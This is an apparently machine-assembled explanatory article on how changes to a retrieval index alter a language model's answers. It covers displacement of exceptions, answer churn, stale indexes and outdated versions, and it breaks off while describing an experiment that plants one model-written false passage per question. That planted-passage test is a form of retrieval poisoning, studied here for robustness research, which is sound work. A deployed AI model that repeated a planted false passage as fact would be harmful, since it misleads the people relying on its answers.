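# Updates to the documents behind a language model: how they change its answers, and how grounding checks and sample review test them

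## How documents in an index become answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Search software first looks through a collection of documents and copies the most relevant extracts into the prompt, the text the model works from. The model then writes an answer. Operators like the method because answers can follow recent documents without retraining, and because a reader can trace an answer back to a source. However, an assistant's answers can also change when somebody adds a guideline, withdraws a policy or rebuilds the search index, even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

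*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system designed to be updated by changing its documents. It combines a model's internal parameters, which only training can change, with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which an operator can replace to change the answers. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model who held each post, once with an index from each date. It got 70% of the 2016 leaders right with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders right with the 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, it got 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders right.

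### From document to prompt

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into eight steps, from the user's question to the finished response. A clinical system built by Lewis (a different Lewis), Thio and colleagues (2025) and described in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* helps illustrate these steps. It answers questions using guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the UK's health service.

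The team first split 300 guidelines, averaging 9,611 words each, into passages, the units that the system stores and retrieves. Their software split the text at headings, divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) into parts that overlapped by 50 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with a neighbour. This produced 10,195 passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues instead used blocks of 100 words, while An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, treated each of about 20.5 million Wikipedia paragraphs as a passage. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The strongest single embedding model in the NICE tests used 2,048 numbers per passage. The passages and their embeddings together make up the index.

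The same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers too. The software multiplies this list by each passage's list, number by number, and adds up the products. A higher sum means a closer match in meaning. One question, about treating a clot in a deep vein through a catheter, scored 0.95 against the relevant paragraph of guidance and 0.15 against a paragraph on hormone replacement therapy. The software keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k is a number the operator chooses.

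The NICE system also ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and merges that ranking with the one from the embeddings. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, then reorders the top candidates. Reranking raised the share of test questions for which the right passage came first from 69.9% to 81.0%. The top ten passages go into the prompt.

An and colleagues put the last step in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is

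r = G(i, D_k, q).

Here q is the question, D_k is the set of k passages that the search returned for it, i is the standing instruction (for example, to use only the documents provided), G is the language model and r is the response. The index affects r only through D_k, but D_k depends on everything in the index, because the search returns the k passages that score highest. Changing the index can therefore change r even when G, i and q stay the same.

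The answer to the same question can also change even if nothing in the system has changed, because generation usually involves some chance. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, had to subtract this background variation before they could attribute any change in answers to the index.

### What counts as an update

An update is any change to the index or to the way the software searches it. Kinds of updates differ in which step they change in the process that turns documents into answers.

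- Adding a document puts new passages and embeddings into the index. The old passages keep their text but have more rivals for the k places. A document counts only once the software has indexed it: in a test in *LENS* (2026), two systems that kept their old index after the collection grew lost about 70 percentage points of evidence recall, the share of the needed evidence that a search finds.
- Revising a document alters the text that reaches the model and, once the software recomputes the embedding, the passage's score as well. A correction to one sentence can move a passage up or down the ranking.
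- Removing a document opens a place, and the passage ranked just below the cut moves up into the prompt. A plain top-k search always returns k passages, so if nothing relevant is left it returns the nearest of what remains.
- Re-cutting moves the boundaries between passages. A rule and its exception that used to share a passage may end up in two, and then perhaps only one of them reaches the model.
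- Re-embedding replaces the embedding model, so that every score changes at once without a word of text changing. According to Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, this normally means encoding the whole collection again and rebuilding the index. Vejendla's alternative is a small converter that translates new questions into the old system of numbers and recovers 95–99% of the retrieval recall of a full re-embedding, though *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that in a complete migration such reuse only defers the work.
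- Changing filters or ranking leaves the stored passages alone and alters which of them make the final cut. A better ordering of identical candidates raised recall in the top ten from 0.757 to 0.902 in *Financial Evidence Crowding* (2026).

Some changes of the last kind are unplanned. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system that searches 382 passages of the American Diabetes Association's standards of care. If its reranker is unavailable, the system uses the embedding ranking alone. An outage could therefore change which passages reach the model without anyone logging an update.

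### A hospital example

This example and the medicine in it are invented. A hospital runs a medicines assistant with k = 3. A doctor asks what dose of tarvexin adults with pneumonia should take. The pharmacy has just added a new dosing guideline, which omits kidney disease because an existing page covers it.

| Passage | Before: score and rank | After: score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| New guideline: "All adults with pneumonia: tarvexin 500 mg twice daily for five days" | not in the index | 0.91, first |
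| Dosing page: "Pneumonia: tarvexin 500 mg twice daily" | 0.86, first | 0.86, second |
| Ward protocol: "Adults with pneumonia: change from drip to tablets after 48 hours" | 0.79, second | 0.79, third |
| Kidney page: "Severe kidney disease: halve each dose of tarvexin" | 0.74, third | 0.74, fourth (left out) |
| Storage page: "Keep tarvexin below 25 °C" | 0.41, fourth (left out) | 0.41, fifth (left out) |

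Before the update, the assistant says the dose is 500 mg twice daily, with each dose halved in severe kidney disease. Afterwards, it says all adults with pneumonia take 500 mg twice daily for five days, and leaves out the kidney exception. The kidney page is still in the index, and its score is still 0.74. Nobody edited it, so a reviewer who went through every document that changed that week would never open it.

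This is displacement, in which a new passage pushes an old one below the cut. A passage at rank j leaves the prompt once k − j + 1 higher-scoring passages arrive. One was enough to displace the kidney page, at rank three of three, while displacing the old dosing page would have taken three. Passages near the cut are therefore the easiest to displace. Exceptions may well be over-represented there, since a question about the ordinary case resembles the ordinary rule more closely than it resembles the exception. A larger k would only delay the problem. With k = 4, the kidney page would have survived this update but dropped out at the next similar one.

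Displacement also occurred in a transport agency's index. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) kept every answer-bearing document in the index while adding others, and the share of answer-bearing documents that reached the top ten fell from 0.975 to 0.750. Questions that need several linked facts seem especially vulnerable. According to *SAG* (2026), a growing collection brings in passages that mention the same people or things, and these can push out the passage that connects one fact to the next. In *SAG2* (2026), accumulating background documents also pushed needed passages out of keyword search's top five results.

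In the table the old passages at least keep their scores. With keyword ranking even that fails. BM25, the keyword formula in the NICE system, gives each word of a question the weight

ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1),

where N is the number of passages in the index and n the number that contain the word, so that rare words count for more. Suppose the hospital holds 1,000 passages and ten of them mention tarvexin. The name then has a weight of 4.56. Now the pharmacy loads a longer guideline that comes to 40 passages, all of which name the drug. N rises to 1,040, n rises to 50, and the weight drops to 3.03. Every old passage about tarvexin gets a new keyword score without any change to its text, and the other words in the question count for relatively more in the ranking.

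### Grounded, correct, current, safe to give

A "right" answer can mean one with any of at least four properties, and an update can improve some of them while worsening others.

An answer is grounded if the passages in the prompt support it, even if those passages are false. It is correct if it is true of the world when the question is asked. It is current if it agrees with the version of the source now in force. It is safe to give if the person who asked can act on it without avoidable harm. Commey (2026) makes a similar distinction between grounded and correct answers in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, noting that a true claim may have no support in the sources provided, and that a supported claim may be false because the source is wrong or the model misread it.

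The hospital's new answer is grounded, almost word for word, in the new guideline. It is also more current than the old answer, which had no five-day limit. But it is wrong because it covers all adults, and patients with severe kidney disease should take half the dose, so it is unsafe for them. A grounding check compares an answer with the passages the model received, so it would find full support in the three passages and would not include the fourth.

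Suppose the model had learned the kidney rule from its training text and added it unprompted. The answer would be correct and safer for the patient. It would also be ungrounded, because no passage in the prompt mentions kidneys, so a strict check would flag it. The same check would pass the dangerous answer that leaves out the rule.

The objection would be reasonable. In a similar example from Commey, with a real drug, the retrieved text covers the side effects of aspirin, and the answer adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, which is true but is not in the text. Commey counts this as a serious failure because the reader cannot verify the claim against the sources and the model's memory may be wrong the next time. Such answers are common enough to matter. On a standard set of search questions, Lewis, Perez and colleagues found that their system correctly answered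 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the right answer.

Whether an answer is current is also separate from whether it is correct. An answer from a withdrawn page is still correct if the new page kept the same dose, while one that repeats a misprint in this morning's guideline is current but wrong. Safety also depends on who is asking. The correct adult dose is unsafe to give a parent who has not mentioned that the patient is a child. Models can produce unsafe answers even from safe passages, as An and colleagues found.

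### Why an update bears on safety

Updates matter for safety because they can change advice that people act on. Most updates presumably improve that advice, and Ning and Li say that a changed answer is not automatically a harm. The hospital's guideline added a five-day limit that the doctor needed, but it also caused the same answer to omit the kidney warning.

The other difficulty is that a test result describes a snapshot, the whole system with the index as it stood at one moment. Seven National Health Service clinicians scored the NICE system's answers to seventy questions and rated the GPT-4.1 version 98.7% accurate. The guidelines in its index dated from 16 July 2025. If an operator loads later guidelines, that score is still decent evidence about the model and the instruction (G and i in the formula), but it is weaker evidence about the answers, because the model may now receive passages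 it did not have during the test.

How much weaker has to be measured. When Ning and Li enlarged an index, on average fewer than two of the eight documents retrieved for a question stayed the same, yet most answers kept their meaning. Earlier test results are therefore still useful, but they cannot be assumed to hold for the new index. Ning and Li conclude that an index rebuild "can be a behavioral release" and should get the same scrutiny as a new model version. Commey argues the same about changes to the instruction i. In one experiment, adding generic rules to a prompt cut the number of document-based test cases that a model passed from 26 of 30 to 9, and Commey recommends rerunning the tests after every such change.

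Rerunning the old tests would catch the hospital's error only if one of their reference answers included the kidney exception. A test that checked for "500 mg twice daily" would pass on both snapshots.

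## Experiments that enlarge or rebuild the index

Researchers can measure how much an update changes answers by enlarging the index, keeping everything else fixed and asking the same questions again. Ning and Li, of Carnegie Mellon University, did this in August 2026.

The documents came from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, and were held in an index that already had seven parts. The main comparison was between a snapshot that could search one part and a snapshot that could search all seven. Other tests used three parts or no search. For each search, the software fetched the eight top-ranked documents and put up to 1,200 characters of each into the prompt. The model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, could use its own knowledge as well as the documents, and could answer "UNKNOWN".

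Ning and Li's main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of queries that people had typed into a search engine. They preregistered it, fixing the questions, the measures and the threshold for a positive result before they had any results. They also preregistered a smaller test on 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They ran every search twice and got identical documents both times, so any difference between two answers from the same snapshot came from the model.

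### Measuring excess answer churn

A single before-and-after comparison would count the model's ordinary variation as an effect of the update. Ning and Li therefore collected two answers to each question from each snapshot. Call the answers before the update x₁ and x₂, and the answers after it y₁ and y₂. Let s be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they do not. Then

w = [s(x₁, x₂) + s(y₁, y₂)] / 2

c = [s(x₁, y₁) + s(x₁, y₂) + s(x₂, y₁) + s(x₂, y₂)] / 4

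Excess answer churn is the mean of w − c over all questions, where w is the agreement within snapshots and c is the agreement across them.

| Answers before | Answers after | w | c | w − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, A | A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B | A, B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the two answers from each snapshot match and none of the four pairs across snapshots do, so the question scores 1. In the middle row, only the earlier snapshot's two answers match, so w = 0.5, and two of the four pairs across snapshots match, so c = 0.5. The question scores 0 even though B is a new answer.

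That zero is reasonable because a single B could easily be ordinary variation. A real shift shows up in the average. Suppose a model always answered A before the update and now answers A or B with equal chance. The later pair will be B, B a quarter of the time, which scores 1. Every other outcome scores 0, so questions like this average 0.25. If the model instead chose between A and B at random both before and after the update, the positive and negative scores cancel and the average is 0. A single before-and-after comparison would show a changed answer to half of those questions.

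Ning and Li used two methods to judge whether answers agreed. They compared the wording after standardising details such as capital letters, and they had a language model judge whether two answers stated the same fact. They gave the model no information about which snapshot each answer came from or which answer was correct.

When answers were compared by wording, 81.188% of the comparisons across snapshots disagreed, but so did 74.750% of the repeats within a snapshot, leaving 6.44 percentage points of excess churn. By meaning, the figures were 21.125% and 10.875%, leaving 10.25 points. Without this correction for disagreement within snapshots, the effect would have looked about twice as large by meaning and more than twelve times as large by wording.

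### What changed and what the accuracy score missed

After the main analysis, Ning and Li repeated the test on 100 of the 400 questions with a larger DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, accessed through a different interface. The table shows all three sets of results for the increase from one part to seven.

| | Natural Questions, V4 Flash | TriviaQA, V4 Flash | Natural Questions, V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 200 | 100 |
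| Excess churn by meaning, in points (95% interval) | 10.25 (7.19 to 13.44) | 2.125 (0.125 to 4.50) | 8.75 (4.00 to 14.25) |
| Excess churn by wording, in points | 6.44 | 3.00 | 7.25 |
| Change in exact-match accuracy, in points | −1.50 | +1.25 | +3.00 |
| Stable flips | 40 | 5 | 6 |

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers whose whole text matches an accepted reference answer. In the main test it fell by only 1.50 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled. Two answers per question gave 800 before-and-after comparisons, of which 46 went from matching to non-matching and 34 went the other way. The change in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 12 matches, not the total of 80 changes.

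The accuracy score also misses the 155 changes from one non-matching answer to another. For example, the model twice dated the birth of Rachel's baby to 4 April 2002 with the smaller index, and twice to 16 May 2002 with the larger one. Neither date matched the reference answer, so the score stayed the same. These counts of changed answers are not corrected for ordinary variation, so some of the changes would have happened without the update.

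The baby's birthday is a stable flip, in which the two answers before the update agree, the two answers after it agree, and the pairs contradict each other. Flips made some answers worse and others better. Asked for the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model switched from the *Devastator*, which matched the reference, to the *Executor*, a different ship. Asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, it switched from "UNKNOWN" to Polly Walker, which is correct.

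There were 40 stable flips among the 400 questions, and in 35 of them none of the four answers matched the reference. Some of the 40 may be due to chance, because a model that picks between A and B at random will produce a stable flip one time in eight even if the update has no effect. Given how often repeated answers disagreed in this test, chance should account for at most about 11 of the 40. Chance flips do not inflate the overall figure of 10.25 points, because negative scores elsewhere cancel them out.

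The retrieved documents changed far more than the answers did. On average, the two lists of eight shared 1.19 documents, and for more than a quarter of the questions they shared none. The answers still agreed in meaning in 78.9% of the comparisons across snapshots. Many web pages presumably contain the same fact, and the model could also answer from what it had learned in training. Questions with stable flips had slightly less overlap between their lists (0.83 documents against 1.23 for the rest), but the statistical tests were inconclusive. An operator who compares only the retrieved documents before and after an update will therefore learn little about which answers have changed.

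The results without search give little support to the idea that a flip means the model has started or stopped relying on its memory. Of the 40 flipped questions, 29 had a consistent answer without any documents. That answer matched only the answer from the smaller index in 11 cases, only the answer from the larger index in 10, and neither in 8.

The answers to twelve questions changed when the index grew from one part to three, and changed again when it grew from three to seven. For six of these questions, the final answer was the same as the original. An operator who tested only the smallest and largest indexes would have found no change in those six, although users of the middle index would have received a different answer.

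Churn was much lower on TriviaQA, probably because the model could already answer most of the questions. Without any documents, it matched the reference answer on 68.25% of them, compared with 17.6% for Natural Questions.

### How far the result carries

The study is careful, but it covers only one model family and one search service. Ning and Li also added the same parts to the index in the same order every time, so they cannot separate the effect of a larger index from the effect of those particular documents. Different web pages might have changed more or fewer answers.

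No human checked the judgements about the answers' meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol re-judged 1,400 pairs of answers and agreed with the original judge, a DeepSeek model, on 95.7% of them. Excess churn on that sample was slightly higher under GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements (11.00 points) than under the DeepSeek model's (9.50). The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the DeepSeek model, though both models could still make the same mistake.

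A more serious limitation is that the model answered more questions correctly without any documents than with the full index: 17.6% against 15.1% on Natural Questions, and 68.25% against 63.75% on TriviaQA. Few operators would deploy such a system. A hospital assistant works from documents that contain facts the model does not know, and operators usually instruct it to follow them. Its answers might therefore depend more on what the search returns, and change more when the index is updated. But a hospital's documents are also more consistent than the open web, which could make the answers change less. The experiment does not show which effect is larger.

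The Polly Walker answer counts towards excess churn as much as the *Executor* answer does, and so does a shift between two reasonable readings of a vague question. An operator still has to read the changed answers to tell whether they got better or worse.

### Smaller additions

Most updates are much smaller than a sevenfold expansion. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 and compared the top fifty results for 100 queries before and after. About 80% of the original results stayed in the top fifty. With one common type of index, the share ranged from 64% to 92%, depending on the query. The documents that stayed kept the same order relative to each other, so the only change was that new documents displaced some of the old ones.

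The 80% is also roughly what to expect if the new documents, which made up 20% of the enlarged collection, were about as relevant as the old ones and so took about 20% of the places. The same reasoning fits Ning and Li's result. If their seven parts were of similar size, the original documents should keep one seventh of the eight places after the expansion, or 1.14. They found 1.19 on Natural Questions and 1.09 on TriviaQA.

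This gives a rough baseline for routine growth. An operator who adds 2% more documents of the same general kind should expect about one question in five to lose a passage from its top ten. But real updates are often aimed at a particular subject. A new dosing guideline may be a tiny fraction of a hospital's documents and still rank first for every question about that drug. The average change across all questions would then be small, even though the results for questions about that drug would have changed a great deal.

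### New embeddings for the same documents

Replacing the embedding model can change the results more than adding documents does. Wang and Tallent gave three embedding models the same 5,000 documents and 100 queries, and compared every document with every query so that search shortcuts could not affect the results. On average, any two models shared between 43% and 54% of their top fifty documents, and they ranked the shared documents in quite different orders.

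The three models were developed separately, and successive versions of a single model may agree more closely. Agreement around rank 50 also matters little for a system that puts only ten passages in the prompt.

A more avoidable problem arises when different models embed the questions and the passages. This can happen if an operator switches the model that encodes questions before re-encoding the stored passages. Vejendla tested this on collections of one million texts. Without conversion, searching the old index with questions encoded by the new model retrieved 59% to 72% of the top ten results that a full re-embedding would have returned. When the old embeddings came from GloVe, a much older and simpler method, the figure was 21%.

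Vejendla estimates that a full re-embedding would interrupt a service of this size for four to eight hours. To avoid this, some operators re-encode the collection gradually, which leaves a mixture of old and new embeddings in the index in the meantime. Vejendla simulated this at a rate of 5% of the collection per hour, using his converter from new embeddings to old. Retraining the converter every hour kept recall above 95% of the ideal for a day, while training it only once, at the start, let recall fall to about 83%. The remaining misses tended to involve rare names and documents on the border between two topics, so an unusual drug could well be among them.

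There is reason to be cautious about these numbers. The older model in the main test represents each text with 384 numbers and the newer one with 768, so software cannot compare the two models' representations directly. Vejendla describes how he handled a mismatch of this kind for GloVe, but not for the main test.

The converter's success rate is also surprisingly high. At best, it should return roughly what the old model would have returned. For that to match 95–99% of the new model's results, the two models would have to return almost the same top ten, whereas Wang and Tallent's models shared about half of their top fifty. The difference may come from the choice of models and texts, but an operator should measure the loss on their own collection before relying on a converter. Vejendla did not test how any of this affected answers.

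### Approximate search after many changes

In a large index, the software sometimes misses the passages with the highest scores. Comparing a question with every stored embedding takes too long, so many vector databases use approximate search, which examines only part of the index. A common design called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each embedding to a few similar ones, and a search follows the links towards the question. Another, called IVF (inverted file), sorts the embeddings into groups and searches only the groups closest to the question. Engineers measure the result by recall, which here means the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search returns. Recall doesn't measure whether those neighbours contain the answer.

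An HNSW index depends on the order in which the software adds the embeddings, because each new one links to those already there. Rebuilding the index from identical documents in a different order can therefore change what it returns. Elliott and Clark (2024), of the search company Marqo, measured this effect in *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, using typical default settings from a survey of existing databases. Deliberately awkward orders changed recall by up to 12.8 percentage points. Adding a shop's products one category at a time, as an operator might, changed it by up to 8 points depending on which category came first. They note that more generous settings avoid many of these losses but make searches slower.

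Xiao and Zhan (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, describe a different problem, in which deletions and insertions can leave some items in an HNSW index with no path leading to them. A search cannot find these "unreachable points". In a document assistant, this fault would be awkward to diagnose because an inventory of the index would still list the passage that the search misses.

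Good maintenance seems to limit the average loss of recall. *FreshDiskANN* (2021) describes a test on an index of 80 million items in which each cycle deleted 10% of the items and inserted as many new ones. Recall stabilized after about twenty of the forty cycles, at a lower level than in the freshly built index. In a similar test with repeated replacements, *MERIT* (2026) reports high and stable recall for its own repair method, while a competing method's recall fluctuated substantially on one of the datasets.

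However, the number of bad searches can grow even when average recall stays steady. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 on a collection of images searched with text. They then ran five rounds of updates, each inserting 10% of the data and deleting the oldest 10%. After each round, they measured the share of queries that missed at least two of the hundred nearest items. This share rose from 13.5% to 22.3% with an IVF index, from 13.8% to 20.0% with FreshDiskANN, and from 11.1% to 16.7% with a widely used HNSW library. It also rose, from 7.9% to 17.5%, with a system that lets the operator set a recall target directly.

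Loh and Lee say that retrieval-augmented generation can usually tolerate missing two items in a hundred because the results are interchangeable. This is often true. If six passages give the same dose, it hardly matters which five reach the model. But no other passage can replace one that contains the only mention of an exception, like the kidney page in the hospital example.

Some losses are also much larger than two in a hundred. Loh and Lee cite an earlier report of an index with an average recall of 0.9 in which 4.8% of queries found none of their true nearest neighbours. An operator who monitors only the average would not know that these queries were returning the wrong passages.

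The choice of test queries made an even bigger difference than the updates. When Loh and Lee tuned indexes with stored items in place of real queries, between 51.4% and 99.6% of real queries fell short of 0.99 recall on the top hundred results. When they tuned with real queries, 4.5% to 18.7% fell short in the cases where the index could reach the target average. An operator who retunes an index after rebuilding it should therefore use questions from actual users. Loh and Lee also propose a search method that guarantees a chosen level of recall for each query with high probability, even after updates, but takes about 2.5 times as long per query as a comparable HNSW index.

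These experiments measured search results, not answers. Ning and Li found that most answers survived when almost all the documents changed, which suggests that a slightly worse search would usually do little damage. This may not hold for questions that only one passage can answer.

### An index that falls behind its documents

*LENS* tests an extreme case of a stale index. The old index covered 5,416 Wikipedia articles, while the collection had grown to 10,808. Two systems, one using keyword search and the other combining keywords with embeddings, had to answer 125 new questions. Most of the articles that supported the answers were missing from the old index.

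| System | Exact match, fresh index | Exact match, old index | Evidence recall, fresh index | Evidence recall, old index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 30.4% | 2.4% | 70.1% | 0.0% |
| Keywords and embeddings | 42.4% | 13.6% | 75.1% | 5.5% |

The design made the fall in evidence recall almost inevitable, but the fall in correct answers is more interesting because the old index appears to have been considerably worse than no index. With no documents, the same model gave a matching answer to 33.6% of the full set of 250 questions, from which these 125 came. The irrelevant passages, or the instructions that came with them, seem to have stopped the model from giving correct answers that it could give without documents.

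Exact-match accuracy counts both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, so the scores don't show which of the two the model gave on those questions. The difference matters to users because they may not look elsewhere after a confident wrong answer, as they would after an abstention.

Scores hardly changed for systems that searched the files directly, without an index. The one that *LENS* proposes went from 69.6% to 67.2%, and a rival went from 72.0% to 72.8%. But on the largest collection in the study, with 21,424 articles, the proposed system took 69 seconds and used about 16,500 tokens per question, while keyword search took 11 seconds and used 1,200 tokens. Building a new keyword index for that collection took four seconds, so at that size it would be easier to rebuild the index whenever the documents change.

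## Experiments with outdated, false and missing documents

An update can leave an old version of a document in the index beside the new one, add a document that contains an error, or remove the only passage that answers a question. Researchers have created each of these conditions on purpose and counted the wrong answers that followed.

### Old and new versions side by side

If a hospital uploads a revised policy and nobody deletes the old one, both can reach the model. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this with edits to Wikipedia. They compared monthly copies from June to November 2024, kept the edits that changed a fact, and had a language model turn each edit into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. They used 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions to test three models from 2024.

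A language model graded each answer as perfect (1 point), missing (0 points, if the system expressed uncertainty) or harmful (−1 point, if it gave incorrect or misleading information). The average score, as a percentage, is the share of perfect answers minus the share of harmful ones. A system that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 80 if it expresses uncertainty on the rest and 60 if it gets the rest wrong.

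The table shows scores for prompts with three passages, one of which always contains the current answer. In the first column of scores, the other two passages resemble the question but don't help answer it. In the remaining columns, an outdated passage replaces one of those two.

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | No outdated passage | Outdated passage, most relevant first | Outdated passage, newest first | Outdated passage, oldest first |
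|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 89 | 67 | 79 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 84 | 48 | 49 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 73 | 35 | 7 | 52 |

With the passages in order of relevance, one outdated passage lowered the largest model's score by 22 points. Its perfect answers fell from 93% to 81%, and its harmful answers rose from 4% to 14%. Unhelpful passages lowered the score much less. With six of them beside the current passage, the same model still scored 88. Ouyang and colleagues report a loss of 20% or more from outdated passages, which fits the results in order of relevance. When the newest passage came first, the largest model lost only 9 points.

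Qwen scored 52 with the newest passage last and 7 with it first, whereas the larger Llama model did better with the newest passage first. An operator who puts the newest passage first for one model should therefore test that order again before switching to another.

The problem persisted even though each prompt gave the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told the model to prefer the most current information. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which passage was current. The largest model gave harmful answers to 4% of the questions where it judged both passages correctly, and to 73% of those where it misjudged both. The figure was 36% where it classed the old passage as outdated but failed to class the new one as current.

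When the search returned the outdated passage without the current one, the models frequently gave wrong answers with confidence. They tended to express uncertainty when it returned neither version, so an outdated document was worse than no relevant document. This is partly a limit on what any model could do, since nothing in such a prompt contradicts the old passage. The answer is grounded in that passage, and the date is the only sign that it may no longer be current.

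The old passages in this test came from earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they closely resembled the new ones. Ouyang and colleagues note that outdated information elsewhere is more varied. An old hospital policy might differ from its replacement in title, layout and author, which could make it easier to recognise as outdated, or harder to connect with the new policy.

### Why a search returns both versions

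Suppose a shop changes "Customers may return goods within 30 days" to "Customers may return goods within 60 days", and a customer asks, "How long do customers have to return goods?" The question contains no number, so a keyword search gives both versions the same score. An embedding does reflect the number, but nothing in the question matches either number. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses the same change from 30 to 60 days as an example and says both versions would be almost equally similar to the question.

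The customer's wording can even favour the old version. If someone who remembers the earlier rule asks, "Do I still have 30 days?", a keyword search will rank the withdrawn version first.

Ouyang and colleagues tested a search engine on old and new versions of the same articles. Without adjustment for age, the top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with the outdated answer for 88%. When they lowered the scores of older documents, the outdated answer appeared for 50% of questions, but the current answer also appeared less often, for 70%, presumably because newer pages about other things ranked above it.

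Xu ran into a similar exchange on a small set of invented company policies, with up to four successive versions of each. The test compared passages by their words, not by embeddings. Plain ranking put an outdated version first for 35% of the questions about current rules. Xu then gave each passage a freshness score that halved every 30 days, and ranked passages by

0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × freshness.

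Outdated versions now came first for only 6.7% of the questions. However, the share of correct results rose only from 50% to 60%, so other errors grew from 15% to about 33%. Some of these errors may have been recent passages on the wrong topic, or the false chat messages that Xu had planted among the policies.

A score based on age can favor a draft from last month that is not in force over a five-year-old guideline that still is. Validity dates or version labels are better where they exist, because software can use them to exclude a withdrawn version completely.

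### Version labels and newer models

In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested version labels on software documentation, where many users have good reason to ask about an old version. They wrote 100 questions about 34 documents. A typical question was whether a particular function was stable in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. A plain search returned passages about the function from versions 14, 15 and 16, which gave different answers.

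Their system uses a language model to read each document's title and version from its first pages, and stores both with the document's passages. For each question, it identifies which version the question is about and searches only that version. It answered all 20 questions of this kind correctly, compared with 11 for plain search. Over all 100 questions, it scored 90%, against 58% for plain search and 64% for GraphRAG, a method that records how the things named in the documents relate to each other.

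Those results came from DeepSeek-R1 70B. With Llama 3 8B, the version-aware system scored only 55%, against 47% for plain search. The same model had to extract the labels, interpret the questions and write the answers, so a weak model could make errors at any of these steps.

Some questions about versions can't be answered from a single passage. To find out when a function was removed, a reader has to notice that one version documents it and the next does not. Huwiler and colleagues had software compare successive versions and store a description of each difference, so that a search could find the change. Their system correctly answered 60% of the questions about undocumented changes, while the other systems answered at most 10%. The test had only ten such questions, and the team designed both the system and the test.

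A doctor who asks for a dose won't name a document version, so the system has to identify the one in force. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) set out to record this. A document's authors and reviewers give it a status, and an assistant receives only published versions. The team tested this on an invented company's documents, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the answers. For each of six documents, they wrote an archived version that contradicted the current one on five facts, then asked one question about each fact, 30 in all.

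The model answered 27 questions correctly with a keyword index that held only current documents, 28 when the index also held the archived versions, and 29 with the team's own system, which selects published documents by their tags. These totals show no sign that the archived versions did any harm.

There was one clear case of harm, though. When asked which error format the company's programming interfaces use, the model confidently gave the archived format after the search returned the old document. Another question failed because both keyword searches missed the page that defines the most serious type of incident, and the model said that it lacked the answer. The tagged system avoided this because a query for the tags "runbook" and "incident" leads to the right page. Choosing those tags is already much of the search, so the comparison somewhat favours the tagged system. Sulpovar's company,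 PromptOwl, also develops the tool.

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection, of about 500,000 generated documents from a fictional company, including messages, support tickets and wiki pages. An update sometimes appeared in a different kind of document from the original. Twenty questions were about facts that a newer document had changed. GPT-5.4 answered 18 correctly with keyword search, 12 with embedding search, and 16 when it explored the files itself with command-line tools.

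Most of the errors probably came from the search. Keyword search found 82.5% of the documents needed for these questions and embedding search found 55%, close to the share of correct answers with each. With keyword search, 90% of the answers to these questions were correct, compared with 69% across all 500 questions, so questions about contradictions between versions were not especially hard. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI software company Onyx, suggest that embedding models have seen little company jargon in training.

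These results suggest that newer models are better than the models of 2024 at choosing between two versions. But the results come from 50 questions about invented companies, and even a better model can't choose the current version if the search returns only the old one.

### One false document among true ones

An outdated document was once correct, and its date may show that it is old, but a document that was wrong from the start may have no such sign. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested how one false passage affects four systems that all use GPT-5-mini.

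The index held about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Korn chose 921 questions for which a plain search returned a passage with the right answer in its top ten results. For each question, another model wrote a passage of 80 to 120 words that gave a wrong answer in the style of the surrounding documents. These passages were not written specifically to rank highly or to discredit other sources. Korn uses them to represent ordinary corruption, such as a wrong entry or a conflicting version of a policy.

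The four systems differ in how they collect and compare evidence:

- The plain system puts the top ten passages into one prompt.
- The agent can search again in different words, and open documents, before it answers.
- The debate system gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model and lets the copies discuss their answers.
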